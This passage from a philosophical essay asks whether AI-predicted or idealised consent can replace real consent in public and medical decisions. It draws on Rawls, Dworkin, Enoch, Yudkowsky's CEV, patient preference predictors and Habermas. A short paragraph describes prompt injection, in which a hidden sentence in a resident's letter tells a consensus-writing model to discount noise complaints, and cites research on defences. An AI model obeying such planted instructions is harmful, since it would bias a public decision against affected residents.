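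But anyone who gives this version of the reply accepts much of Hayek's point, since the system stays accurate only because some people still bargain or deliberate for real. The arrangement also provides no way to discover what is peculiar to the other nine streets, such as a bedroom over a loading bay, unless residents there can object and make proposals too. Real talks would be the most expensive part of the arrangement, and after a few years of good predictions they would be easy to cut from the budget. If they were cut, the council would have no recent evidence that the predictions were still good.

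## Whether predicted consent counts as consent

Suppose the council buys a system that perfectly predicts what people would say at the end of a long meeting, taking into account anything they would learn or invent there. It predicts that the tenant above the bakery would agree to electric vans until eleven, and the council adopts the rule without contacting her. When she complains about the first van, an officer correctly tells her that she would have said yes if anyone had asked.

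The officer is relying on predicted consent, which is what she would say if the council asked her. Idealised consent is what she would say under better conditions, for example if she understood the noise measurements and her landlord didn't own one of the shops. Both are hypothetical, whereas actual consent requires her to do something, such as signing a form or saying yes.

If the council asked her tomorrow, she might agree because she assumes the vans are coming anyway, but refuse if she knew the council had a choice. Or she might refuse because she imagines diesel lorries, but agree after hearing an electric van. Actual consent can rest on the same mistakes, but she would at least have made the decision herself.

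### A contract nobody made

Philosophers argued about hypothetical consent long before anyone could build an AI to simulate people's preferences. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society in an "original position", where they don't know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. He argued that they would give everyone as much political liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for all, and would allow inequalities in wealth and power only if these benefit the worst-off. No one has ever chosen under these conditions, so Rawls was relying on idealised consent.

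In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin assumed that Rawls was right about what these people would choose, and asked why their choice should matter to anyone else. He wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A real contract is itself a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they misjudged their interests when they signed, and a hypothetical one provides no such reason.

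He gives the example of two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. The second player would certainly have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the possibility before the game. But this hypothetical agreement doesn't commit him to anything and only draws attention to the real argument, which is that abandoning the hand is fair. If he could answer that argument, there would be no promise still requiring him to abandon the hand.

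What a person would agree to can also change as they learn more. Dworkin imagines an owner who would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Dworkin says that no court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, last month the tenant might have accepted £200 a year for giving up her quiet nights, before she heard that people on the next street got £600. The council can't hold her to the lower figure, however accurately its system predicted her answer at the time.

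Dworkin adds that it matters why someone would have agreed. A player might have accepted another player's unfair-sounding rule because he badly wanted to play, and then he is lucky that the other player never insisted on it. A system that predicts how a negotiation would end has to take account of who would give in first. If the tenant would have agreed only because the shops would have worn her down, she can reply that she is glad the meeting never happened.

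Rawls's answer, which Dworkin quotes, is that the conditions of the original position are ones that people already accept, or could come to accept after reflection. For example, people in the original position don't know their own talents, which reflects the belief that the talented shouldn't be able to demand better terms. On this view, the imagined contract shows which principles are justified, but doesn't create an obligation to obey them. Dworkin also uses this kind of argument in his own theory of justice, as Clayton (2015) points out in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*.

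If Rawls's answer is right, the council can use its system's output as part of an argument. Perhaps fully informed residents would accept vans until eleven because the vans are quiet and the shops are paying for new windows. Those are good reasons, and the council can give them to the tenant. She can then dispute them, which she can't do if the council tells her only that she would have agreed.

### Reasonable and wrongful refusals

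In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. He judged whether a rejection is reasonable by comparing individuals' objections one by one, so that small benefits to many people don't simply add up to outweigh a serious burden on one.

The seven-hour bargain may fail this test. It leaves the tenant above the bakery slightly worse off than she would be under the ban, although residents gain on average. At six hours and forty minutes she would lose nothing, and the shops would still gain about 10.7 instead of 12. Her objection to seven hours looks reasonable because the others would give up so little to spare her any loss.

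The tenant's answer, even if predicted correctly, doesn't settle which objections are reasonable. She might accept seven hours because she hates arguments, and a shopkeeper might reject everything short of all-night deliveries. A system could help by working out who bears which burdens, but somebody still has to judge the objections and defend that judgement.

David Estlund's theory of "normative consent", from *Democratic Authority* (2008), is about what people ought to agree to. Suppose a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant organising help for the injured tells a passenger to follow her instructions. He refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that his refusal is wrong and therefore has no effect, so he has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. He would have that duty even if she had never asked for his agreement.

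Edmundson (2011) replies that consent theories, including this one, don't have enough of the virtues of real consent to justify political obligation. Some wrongful refusals clearly do count. If somebody withdraws consent to sex out of spite, the partner must still stop. Estlund accepts this and suggests that people may have a stronger interest in preventing others from imposing on them than in avoiding a duty to obey. Night deliveries impose noise on people in their bedrooms, so a resident's refusal may still count under Estlund's theory, even if the reasons for it are bad.

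Under his theory, a perfect forecast would also be of little use to the council. The council would need to know what the tenant is morally required to accept, but its system could predict only what she would accept. A developer could build a view of residents' duties into the system, but the system could then dismiss any refusal as wrongful.

### What consent protects

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) looks for cases in which hypothetical consent does matter. In one, two unconscious patients arrive at a hospital needing blood transfusions to survive. One would agree if she were awake, but the other would refuse because she is a Christian Scientist and her religion matters deeply to her. Enoch stipulates that surviving would be equally good for both, and that neither has consented or refused. He is still sure that treating one differs morally from treating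 the other.

This gives Enoch a reply to the objection that consent adds nothing to the argument once we know the reasons for it. A patient might want the transfusion because she fears death, loves her family, or has a philosophy paper to finish. Her doctor doesn't need to know which, and it may be enough that she would say yes. Enoch finds the reply less convincing when a theory appeals to what people would accept if they were rational or moral, because the reasons then seem to provide all the justification. He considers Estlund's theory especially vulnerable to the objection.

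A third patient would refuse the transfusion only because he is afraid of needles, and he wishes he weren't. If he arrives unconscious, treating him hardly seems a problem. Enoch concludes that consent protects, among other things, non-alienation, which means living by commitments one regards as one's own. The Christian Scientist's faith is such a commitment, but this patient's fear of needles isn't.

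Consent also protects sovereignty, or having the last say. Enoch describes his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but he thinks the decision about his own dinner belongs to him. Once he has asked for the salt, she can't respect his sovereignty by pointing out that he would decide differently under other conditions. So hypothetical consent can't serve sovereignty, though it can sometimes serve non-alienation.

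Enoch thinks both matter in politics, and he is especially confident that sovereignty does. If a dictatorship governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments, that would count in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. He calls attempts to base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

The council's system could still help, for example by warning that a delivery slot would disturb a family's sabbath, which a questionnaire about decibels would miss. But it can't exercise the tenant's share in the decision for her. Her share is small because several hundred neighbours have one too. Although she can't expect to decide the matter alone, as Enoch does with his salt, she can still expect to use her share herself.

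Even as a forecast, a predicted "yes" can leave out whether the person would mind not being asked. Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. If you relied on a system that predicted only his answer, you would take the book and offend him. The council should therefore also find out whether the tenant would accept not being asked. If a perfect system predicts that she would agree to the vans but object to being left out, the prediction itself gives the council a reason to call her.

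### What humanity would want if it knew more

The most ambitious proposal for acting on idealised consent is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that a superintelligent AI should begin by acting on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. The AI should act where these wishes agree.

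Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew the relevant facts.

Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. "Spread" means that Fred's future wishes are unpredictable. "Muddle" means that they contradict each other, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the present Fred. He would agree at once about the diamond, but he might need years of education to understand other wishes, and the most distant ones might be incomprehensible to him.

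Agreement among the improved wishes depends on their strength and clarity as well as on numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. The result needn't be permanent, because Yudkowsky wants the system to work out what kind of AI, laws or constitution people would prefer, and then replace itself if necessary. It should stop if people would not want a machine to act on their extrapolated wishes.

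This resembles the check that the council needs, but in Yudkowsky's design, the system also predicts whether people would object to it. Such predictions are harder to test when they concern people's idealised wishes. Suppose the council's system predicts that 60% of residents would accept the vans if asked tomorrow. If the council asks 200 of them and only 35% accept, the prediction was wrong. If the system instead predicts what residents would say after learning about the vans, the council can inform some of them and then ask. Deliberative polls provide this kind of test, which exposed the errors in the AI simulations of the Shin-Kori panel.

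The test stops working once the imagined person is much wiser or kinder than the real one. If residents still refuse after three days of briefings, the system's defenders can say the residents haven't yet learned enough. Two systems could attribute opposite wishes to the improved version of the same tenant, and nothing the real tenant said would show which was right. Somebody also has to decide what counts as wiser or kinder. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes decide that as far as possible, but he acknowledges that programmers must still choose the initial procedure.

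Yudkowsky saw the danger of people using this idea on one another. Among humans, he argues, if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He applies a different standard to a superintelligent AI because obeying Fred could be just as dangerous as overriding him. An AI that warned Fred that a wish would kill him and then granted it would not be helping him.

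Yudkowsky's precautions for the AI treat "yes" and "no" differently. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI might prevent people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them. When people's wishes are too unpredictable, it should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Within two days, Yudkowsky changed his mind about parts of the design and decided that the rules about yes and no might not belong in its first version.

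The council could still adopt the distinction by letting a predicted objection delay a rule and prompt a meeting, but never adopting a rule on predicted agreement alone. A mistaken prediction of objection would waste the council's evening, while residents could lose months of sleep if their agreement were wrongly predicted.

### When the patient can't answer

Doctors already act on predicted wishes. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose brain is damaged by lack of oxygen after her heart stops at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

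In many countries, whoever decides for someone who cannot decide for herself must use substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question of what she would have decided from the moral claim that others should then do it. Better predictions help answer the factual question but don't support the moral claim.

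Dworkin accepted the moral claim in cases like that of a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the doctor has every reason to think the man would agree to a transfusion, that helps justify giving him one, even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. His will already favoured the transfusion when the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. In Enoch's terms, an unconscious man can't exercise sovereignty, but he still has commitments that a doctor can respect or violate.

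Relatives often predict these wishes badly. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations and asked their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, to guess the answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers, and over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment the patient needed to stay alive.

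Surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that patient-chosen surrogates did no better than legally assigned ones, and that earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. A 2024 review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. At least one study in that review, however, found that earlier conversations helped.

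Even accurate predictions may show little knowledge of the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment after a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a drug that dissolves blood clots 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a doctor who had never met them could have done slightly better by assuming that everyone did. Digital twins have the same weakness when a simple average predicts people's answers just as well.

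### Predicting patients with software

If relatives are unreliable, statistics might help. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) dates the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007 and a formal proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to 2014. They suggested asking a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and recording characteristics such as their age, religion and education. A model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

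Critics objected that this doesn't respect the patient as an individual, since her own values and reasons might differ from those of people like her. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on text by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and interviews from when she was well. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved.

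*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working predictor, built with other machine-learning methods. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information that medical records usually contain, and a third on richer personal data. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. This would be useful for a patient who has no relatives, but even the most accurate model was wrong about nearly three in ten people.

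It isn't obvious what such a system should predict. A post on a BMJ medical ethics blog describes would-be developers of a resuscitation tool who couldn't decide whether to train it to predict the instruction in the patient's file, what the patient would have wanted, what doctor and patient would have agreed after a discussion, or whether doctors would in fact attempt resuscitation. A system that predicts what doctors do could be very accurate and still repeat their habit of ignoring patients' wishes.

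In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to all the published criticisms they could find. Some critics say that software can't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply convincingly that if a grandson correctly remembers that his grandfather refused long-term life support, nobody ignores this because the grandson can't explain why. They also reply convincingly to critics who demand certainty that a prediction matches the patient's wishes, pointing out that no relative can offer that certainty either.

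Earp and colleagues' answer on accuracy is weaker. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped build the Swiss predictor, warn that a personalised model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that developers can test and fix, but digital twins showed the same fault in Peng and colleagues' tests. Current methods may well fail patients with unusual wishes, who have the most to gain from a personal predictor.

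Testing the predictor on real patients is also hard. An unconscious patient can't confirm the prediction, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Researchers therefore compare predictions with what healthy people say about imagined situations, but those answers may not be stable. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them across five scenarios. Their lifestyle preferences stayed much the same, but their goals for care and the trade-offs they would accept between pain and cost varied more.

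The philosopher Jakob Thrane Mainz raises an objection that resembles the case of the borrowed book. He argues that patients may care how others work out their wishes, and may not want anyone to infer them from old social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that people should be able to choose in advance whether to have a predictor, which data it may use, and how much weight it gets compared with their family. This is a good answer, but it depends on getting actual consent to the method. When a patient has left no such permission, Earp and colleagues consider several options, including asking her relatives, but don't choose between them.

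*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (May 2026) rejects the personalised predictor and proposes a different AI system. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients supported the idea of a preference predictor, but surrogates wanted to decide for themselves how to use the predictions. Earp and colleagues likewise want their predictor to supplement human judgement in most cases. Even where predicted wishes have the strongest claim, most supporters want a person to make the decision, with software as an adviser.

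Medicine relies on these wishes because the patient can't speak and somebody still has to choose. Prediction is therefore most defensible when nobody can ask the person. The choice about artificial feeding is also mainly about one patient's life, so her predicted wish doesn't have to be weighed against several hundred others. Neither justification applies to the council, because it can ask the residents and they disagree with each other.

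### Emergencies

Urgency can make it impossible to ask for consent even when someone is fully conscious. In an example that Enoch adapts from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a dangerous bridge, and a woman who knows about the danger doesn't speak his language. She may hold him back, because he would presumably agree if he knew. Once an interpreter has explained the danger, the woman can ask him.

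Suppose a flood closes the bypass one evening, and lorries carrying hospital supplies have to use the shopping street. The council can't consult several hundred people that night, so it can reasonably act on a prediction that they would accept the noise. By the following week it can ask them, and the prediction alone is no longer enough justification. The same limit applies to the AI assistant in the Resource-Rational Contractualism tests, which was seeking an email from an unreachable colleague's archive. The assistant has a better case for guessing than the council usually does, but only until the colleague can answer.

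Predictions in an emergency are safest when nearly everyone wants the same thing. Doctors could give the stroke patients the clot-dissolving drug without knowing much about them. But the study also asked about joining a clinical trial whose design changes as results come in. In 43 of the 200 pairs, the surrogate would have enrolled a patient who didn't want to take part, and overall agreement between surrogates and patients was no better than chance. Urgency may still force somebody to guess when people differ this much, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate.

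Officials can also create the urgency by delaying. If the council has known for a year that the bypass will close for repairs, it can't wait until the night before and then say there is no time to ask residents. Predictions make such delays more tempting, because an official can always produce a last-minute estimate of what residents want.

### People who don't exist yet

Nobody can ask people who will be born in a hundred years what they want, and they have no wishes yet for a system to discover. The unconscious man in Dworkin's example, by contrast, already had a will that favoured the transfusion. Future people's values will depend partly on what we do, and the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that our choices also affect which people are born. If we build a city around lorries, its future inhabitants may be content with lorries, but that would be a poor reason to build it that way.

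Even when we can't ask someone, predicted consent can therefore count only if there is an actual person whose wishes or commitments the prediction could get right. We can reasonably assume that future people will have interests such as clean water and freedom from disease, but an argument from those interests doesn't need to mention consent. Somebody can make that argument on their behalf in a real discussion, where others can challenge it. An AI system that speaks as a citizen of 2126 may help people imagine the consequences of a decision, but it has no better claim to know that citizen's wishes than anyone else does.

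Yudkowsky's proposal counts the wishes of people alive now, so it considers later generations through what we want for them. He also says that where humanity's course is unpredictable, the system should keep options open and wait for people to decide. The same approach suits public decisions. The rule on night deliveries hardly affects future residents, because anyone who moves in later can ask the council to change it. If the council wanted to demolish the flats and build a lorry depot, it would have much more reason to worry about people it can't consult.

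## What a real procedure gives besides its result

A vote also binds people who never consented to its result. If 55% of a street's residents vote for night deliveries, the tenant above the bakery has to live with the vans even though she voted no. So lack of consent can't be the whole objection to a simulation. Anyone who thinks she should accept the vote but not the simulation has to explain what the vote gave her that a simulation would not.

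Two streets might have the same rule allowing electric vans until eleven. Residents of the first voted for it, while on the second the council's system correctly predicted that residents would have. If procedures have only instrumental value, meaning that they matter only for their results, the second street's residents have lost nothing and avoided the trouble of a vote. If a procedure also has value in itself, they have lost something, even though they got the rule they would have chosen. Most people think criminal trials have value in themselves. A guilty man has a complaint if the state jails him without a trial, even if a jury would certainly have convicted him.

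The two kinds of value may be connected. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) mentions the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that democracy is valuable in itself only if it also works. Voting would be worth little if officials threw the ballots away.

### Why one mind can't decide for everyone

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), after whom Google DeepMind named its AI mediator, argued that people have to test shared norms in real discussion. He was responding to Immanuel Kant, who told people to act only on rules they could will everyone to follow, a test anyone can apply alone. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that Kant assumed each of us can imagine everyone else's situation. This may work where people live similar lives, but where they don't, each person has to judge a norm from their own understanding of themselves and the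 world, and be willing to revise that understanding after hearing the others.

Habermas's discourse principle, (D), holds that a norm can be valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse. A second principle, (U), specifies what they must all be able to accept jointly and without coercion, namely the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if people generally followed the norm.

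Habermas uses "discourse" to mean an exchange of reasons under certain rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of them. Anyone who can speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may coerce them into silence. If the council runs a simulation instead, the tenant can do none of these things, however well an artificial version of her does them.

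Better AI would weaken only part of Habermas's case. He thinks a person who reasons alone will misunderstand others, and a system that has read everyone's letters might make fewer such mistakes than any resident. But he also thinks agreement does something different for norms than for facts. Residents' agreement about how loud a van is can at most be evidence, because their opinions don't change the noise level. But if they agree that vans should stop at eleven, they help make that norm valid, because they are setting a norm they will have to follow. He calls each person's yes or no "nonsubstitutable". On this view, even a perfect prediction of agreement would leave out part of what makes the norm valid.

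The word "could" in (D) is a problem for this argument, because if possible agreement is enough, a good enough predictor might find valid norms without a meeting. The philosopher Christopher McMahon finds a similar ambiguity in (U). (U) might require only that everyone's separate judgments coincide, in which case a system could predict them one at a time. Or it might require a single joint judgment, which McMahon considers incoherent because everyone would have to wait for everyone else's verdict before reaching their own.

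Habermas also has to let participants speak for absent people, because nobody can assemble everyone a norm affects, including the unborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is little difference between a real discussion in which two people imagine everyone else's views and one person imagining them alone. Much the same objection applies to a citizens' panel of forty people in a town of ten thousand.

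These objections make it hard to derive a ban on simulation from (D). They do less to undermine the idea that it matters who makes a norm. Residents who missed a panel's meeting can still tell the council that the panel misunderstood them, and others then have to answer. Habermas's argument applies better to panels than to bargaining. He distinguishes agreement based on shared reasons from a contract that each side accepts for its own advantage, and a deal between shops and residents would mostly be a contract.

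### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali reach a similar conclusion without relying on (D). They reviewed projects that use large language models to summarise public comments, combine opinions, represent voters or run discussions, and judged them by six values that democratic theorists widely recognise.

They value three of these for their own sake. Equality means everyone has the same standing in the procedure that ultimately controls public power, even though only some people hold office. Authorisation means officials act with citizens' permission and have to answer to them. Participation matters because an active political life can be part of living well.

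The other three are practical benefits. Conciliation helps people with conflicting interests live together, partly because a group that can block a decision forces the others to seek a compromise. Transformation is the change in people's preferences when they engage with one another. Collective intelligence means making better decisions by drawing on what many people know.

Lazar and Manuali begin their assessment of AI representatives by conceding that politicians often represent voters badly and that an AI agent could probably follow a voter's preferences more faithfully. They say the experiment is worth running because, with a fair rule for combining the agents' votes, citizens might get some benefits of constant participation with no more effort than they make now.

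Nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent. Existing projects also treat preferences as fixed, because they extrapolate from one survey. Surveying people several times would help, but Lazar and Manuali also value changing your mind through a direct encounter with someone who disagrees. The agents in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* failed to reproduce how a real panel's opinions changed. Even if they had succeeded, a conversation between an artificial neighbour and an artificial nurse would not help anyone on the shopping street understand the real night-shift nurse any better.

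They also doubt that a population of agents would be as wise as a population of people. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if its members are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. If 101 such voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 101 agents run on one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

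Lazar and Manuali conclude that using AI agents as political representatives seems a bad idea "on first principles". They would rather use language models outside formal decision-making, to help citizens find information, translate it and follow public debate. They add that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when a developer chooses how a chatbot talks to users.

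Some losses also matter more than others for the street's residents. Most would never have gone to a meeting, so a simulation deprives few of participation. But it affects every resident's equal standing and power to hold the council to account.

A system that invents options may not make up for this, because Lazar and Manuali doubt that politics lacks options. They expect people in an open debate to propose a wide enough range of policies, and whether a compromise succeeds depends on the strength of the competing interests. They suspect that AI-written statements win approval in experiments partly because the statements are vague and little is at stake. In a real dispute, people would soon link the same statements to one political side or another.

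The argument is less persuasive for a shopping street than for a familiar national dispute, because perhaps nobody on the street has thought of keeping the rear yard clear. It also depends on an open debate to produce the options, and a council that replaced the debate with a simulation would lose that source of options.

### What the losing side can check

Lazar and Manuali's most important argument is that people with conflicting interests can live together peacefully only if the losers usually accept defeat, and that losers need a reason to accept it. A majority vote gives the tenant a reason because everybody understands it, and she can watch the count and see that her side lost by 188 votes to 212. This reason is strong but not decisive, especially for a minority that always loses, so Lazar and Manuali also want constitutional protection for such minorities and for basic rights.

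A published formula can do nearly as well. If the council uses the Borda count to combine residents' rankings, anyone who has the rankings can repeat the arithmetic. But if a language model reads everyone's letters and writes a verdict, no explicit rule connects the letters to the result. The model's output can also depend on random sampling, so a second run on the same letters may produce a different verdict.

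The tenant also can't tell whether the model favours businesses or whether somebody has interfered with it. The haulier might have hidden a sentence in his letter telling the model to treat noise complaints as exaggerated, which researchers call prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI systems that write consensus statements and tested defences such as detecting the hidden instructions and training models to resist them. People have more reason to try this when more is at stake.

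Lazar and Manuali conclude that a procedure for reconciling competing interests has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They argue that language models don't meet these conditions now and perhaps never will.

Their argument works best against a model that reads letters and writes a verdict. They extend it to AI agents that vote on individuals' behalf, but there the last step can be an ordinary count. The tenant can check that count like any other, but not the votes that go into it. Suppose the system predicts 212 households in favour and 188 against. If 13 of the 212 are really opposed and the other predictions are right, the vans should have lost. A model that is right about three households in four would be wrong about roughly 100 of the 400. The tenant would have to suspect fraud or a miscount to doubt a real vote, but ordinary prediction error is reason enough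 to doubt this one.

### Real procedures have faults too

Defenders of simulation can object that this compares a flawed model with an ideal vote. Real meetings favour people with free time and people who speak well in public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents that know their users' preferences could attend on their behalf, which would make taking part easier and represent more people's views.

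A nurse who works nights can't easily attend evening meetings, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. But she can vote by post, so for a street of 400 households, the council should compare a simulation with a postal vote as well as with a panel that meets for several days. A simulation counts everybody, but in earlier tests digital twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, who may also be less likely to attend meetings.

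Elected councillors also decide for people who are absent, and sometimes misjudge what those people want. But residents chose them in a vote that counted everyone equally, can demand reasons from them, and can remove them. Residents keep this control if the councillors use a simulation as advice and defend the decision as their own, but lose it if the councillors approve whatever the system proposes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that people can hand over their judgment in this way through automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output by default.

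Publishing more about the system would answer some of Lazar and Manuali's complaints. The council could commit to one version of the model, publish its instructions, and draw the random seed in public like a lottery number. An outside expert with access to the model and the data could then reproduce the result. The council could also send each household its predicted vote and invite corrections, though if every household replied, the council would have held a vote.

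Being able to reproduce a result doesn't make it easier to justify. *The Digital Gorilla* describes a grading system that systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools because of past patterns of performance. A student could have rerun such a program and received the same unfair grade each time. The state had delegated its authority over education to an algorithm so opaque that officials couldn't defend its decisions through normal administrative or legal channels, and the failure damaged the state's legitimacy.

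### Voting to adopt a simulation

Suppose residents vote in a real ballot to let a simulation settle delivery rules from now on. The tenant then loses because of a prediction, but she had an equal vote on whether to use predictions, and she could check how those votes were counted. Communities already authorise procedures other than voting, such as lotteries for choosing panels and formulas for distributing grants, so it would be odd if they could never authorise a simulation.

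The law on government agencies suggests how far such permission might go. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that administrative law sharply limits agencies' power, even where they have more expertise than legislators and courts. It mentions three American doctrines that AI might violate. The nondelegation doctrine restricts how much lawmaking power a legislature may give away. Procedural due process entitles people to fair treatment, often including a hearing, before the state takes something from them. Equal protection restricts unequal treatment.

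Residents could let the system, for two years, set a closing time between eight and midnight on existing shopping streets, with a hearing for any household that would be unusually affected. If they instead authorised it to do whatever was best for the town, they would have little idea what they had agreed to.

The vote would also bind people who opposed it or moved in later, as other laws do, so those people need a way to repeal the decision. Residents have to vote on renewing the system themselves. If the council used the system to predict whether they wanted to keep it, its own output would authorise its continued use. A majority also can't make an unfair system fair by voting for it. Residents who sleep at the back might vote for a model that often misjudges the tenants who sleep over the loading bays.

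A prior vote can therefore restore much of the lost equality and authorisation. It can't give residents back the chance to learn from one another, but they may decide that delivery hours aren't important enough to spend their evenings discussing.

It is unclear whether voters would support such a system. Gudiño-Rosero reports that in a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, 25% favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2024 study, more than 60% approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. Yet voters have shown little interest in AI candidates. In Tama City, near Tokyo, an "AI mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022. The two elections may have differed in other ways, and an AI politician isn't the same as a limited simulation, but support in a survey doesn't guarantee votes in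 an election.

### Who controls the model

Even after a fair vote, whoever runs the system chooses the data, the wording of the question, the instructions and when to stop. In the Korean experiments, one extra sentence of instructions made nearly half the agents stop changing sides. If the supplier updates the model a month after the vote, residents will live under the decisions of a system they never approved.

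Weinberg argues that public bodies often lack staff who can evaluate AI tools, so they depend on private vendors whose interests may differ from the public's. Vendors interpret loose specifications generously, and governments routinely give up their right to audit the algorithms or exercise it poorly. A vendor can also change its software or terms without asking, or withdraw the product. Weinberg compares this dependence to privatising election infrastructure, but says it has attracted far less regulation. Gudiño-Rosero adds that the training data of many language models are proprietary and could be open to manipulation.

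The people who buy such systems may also like them more than the people who have to live with the results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers.

Errors can also stay hidden even when nobody acts in bad faith. Weinberg imagines a state that receives 15,000 comments on health policy in three languages. Spanish speakers are particularly worried about care for undocumented residents, but the AI summary files their comments under "access and affordability". Neither they nor the organisers can easily discover this, because nobody has time to read all the comments.

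Weinberg proposes independent tests of whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and would ban from public deliberation any tool that fails. Other proposals include certification, publicly funded open-source platforms, and showing participants how the system classified what they said. The council could add a rule that any change to the model or its instructions suspends the system's authority until an independent auditor has tested the new version. Residents would then have to trust the auditor, but they could know who the auditor was and dismiss them.

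### Helping losers accept a result

Whether people accept a procedure is easier to study than whether it is legitimate. Political scientists use the term losers' consent for people's willingness to accept a result they opposed. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase losers' consent by introducing losers to other participants' experiences.

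Their randomised experiment had 181 American participants. About half had given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and their views on work. Everyone then voted on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half of each group also saw an interactive chart of other participants, arranged by a model's prediction of how strongly they would support the proposal. Those who saw the chart had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to those people describe their experiences in their own voices. They listened for about six minutes on average. Finally, everyone saw a decision that went against their own vote.

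People who saw the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and said they understood the decision better, by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, by 0.34, though this effect was less certain. Their support for the policies didn't measurably change. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but also seemed to weaken the chart's effect. Among people who had been interviewed, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had invested more in the process may have reacted more strongly to losing.

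Follow-up conversations with 22 participants give mixed support to Lazar and Manuali's view of majority voting. One participant thought the process was fair because it was basically a vote and the majority had won. Another complained that a majority is "not a reason", because it doesn't show whether a policy is good for business. Some losers evidently want an explanation as well as a count they can check.

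### Attitudes to AI in discussion and bargaining

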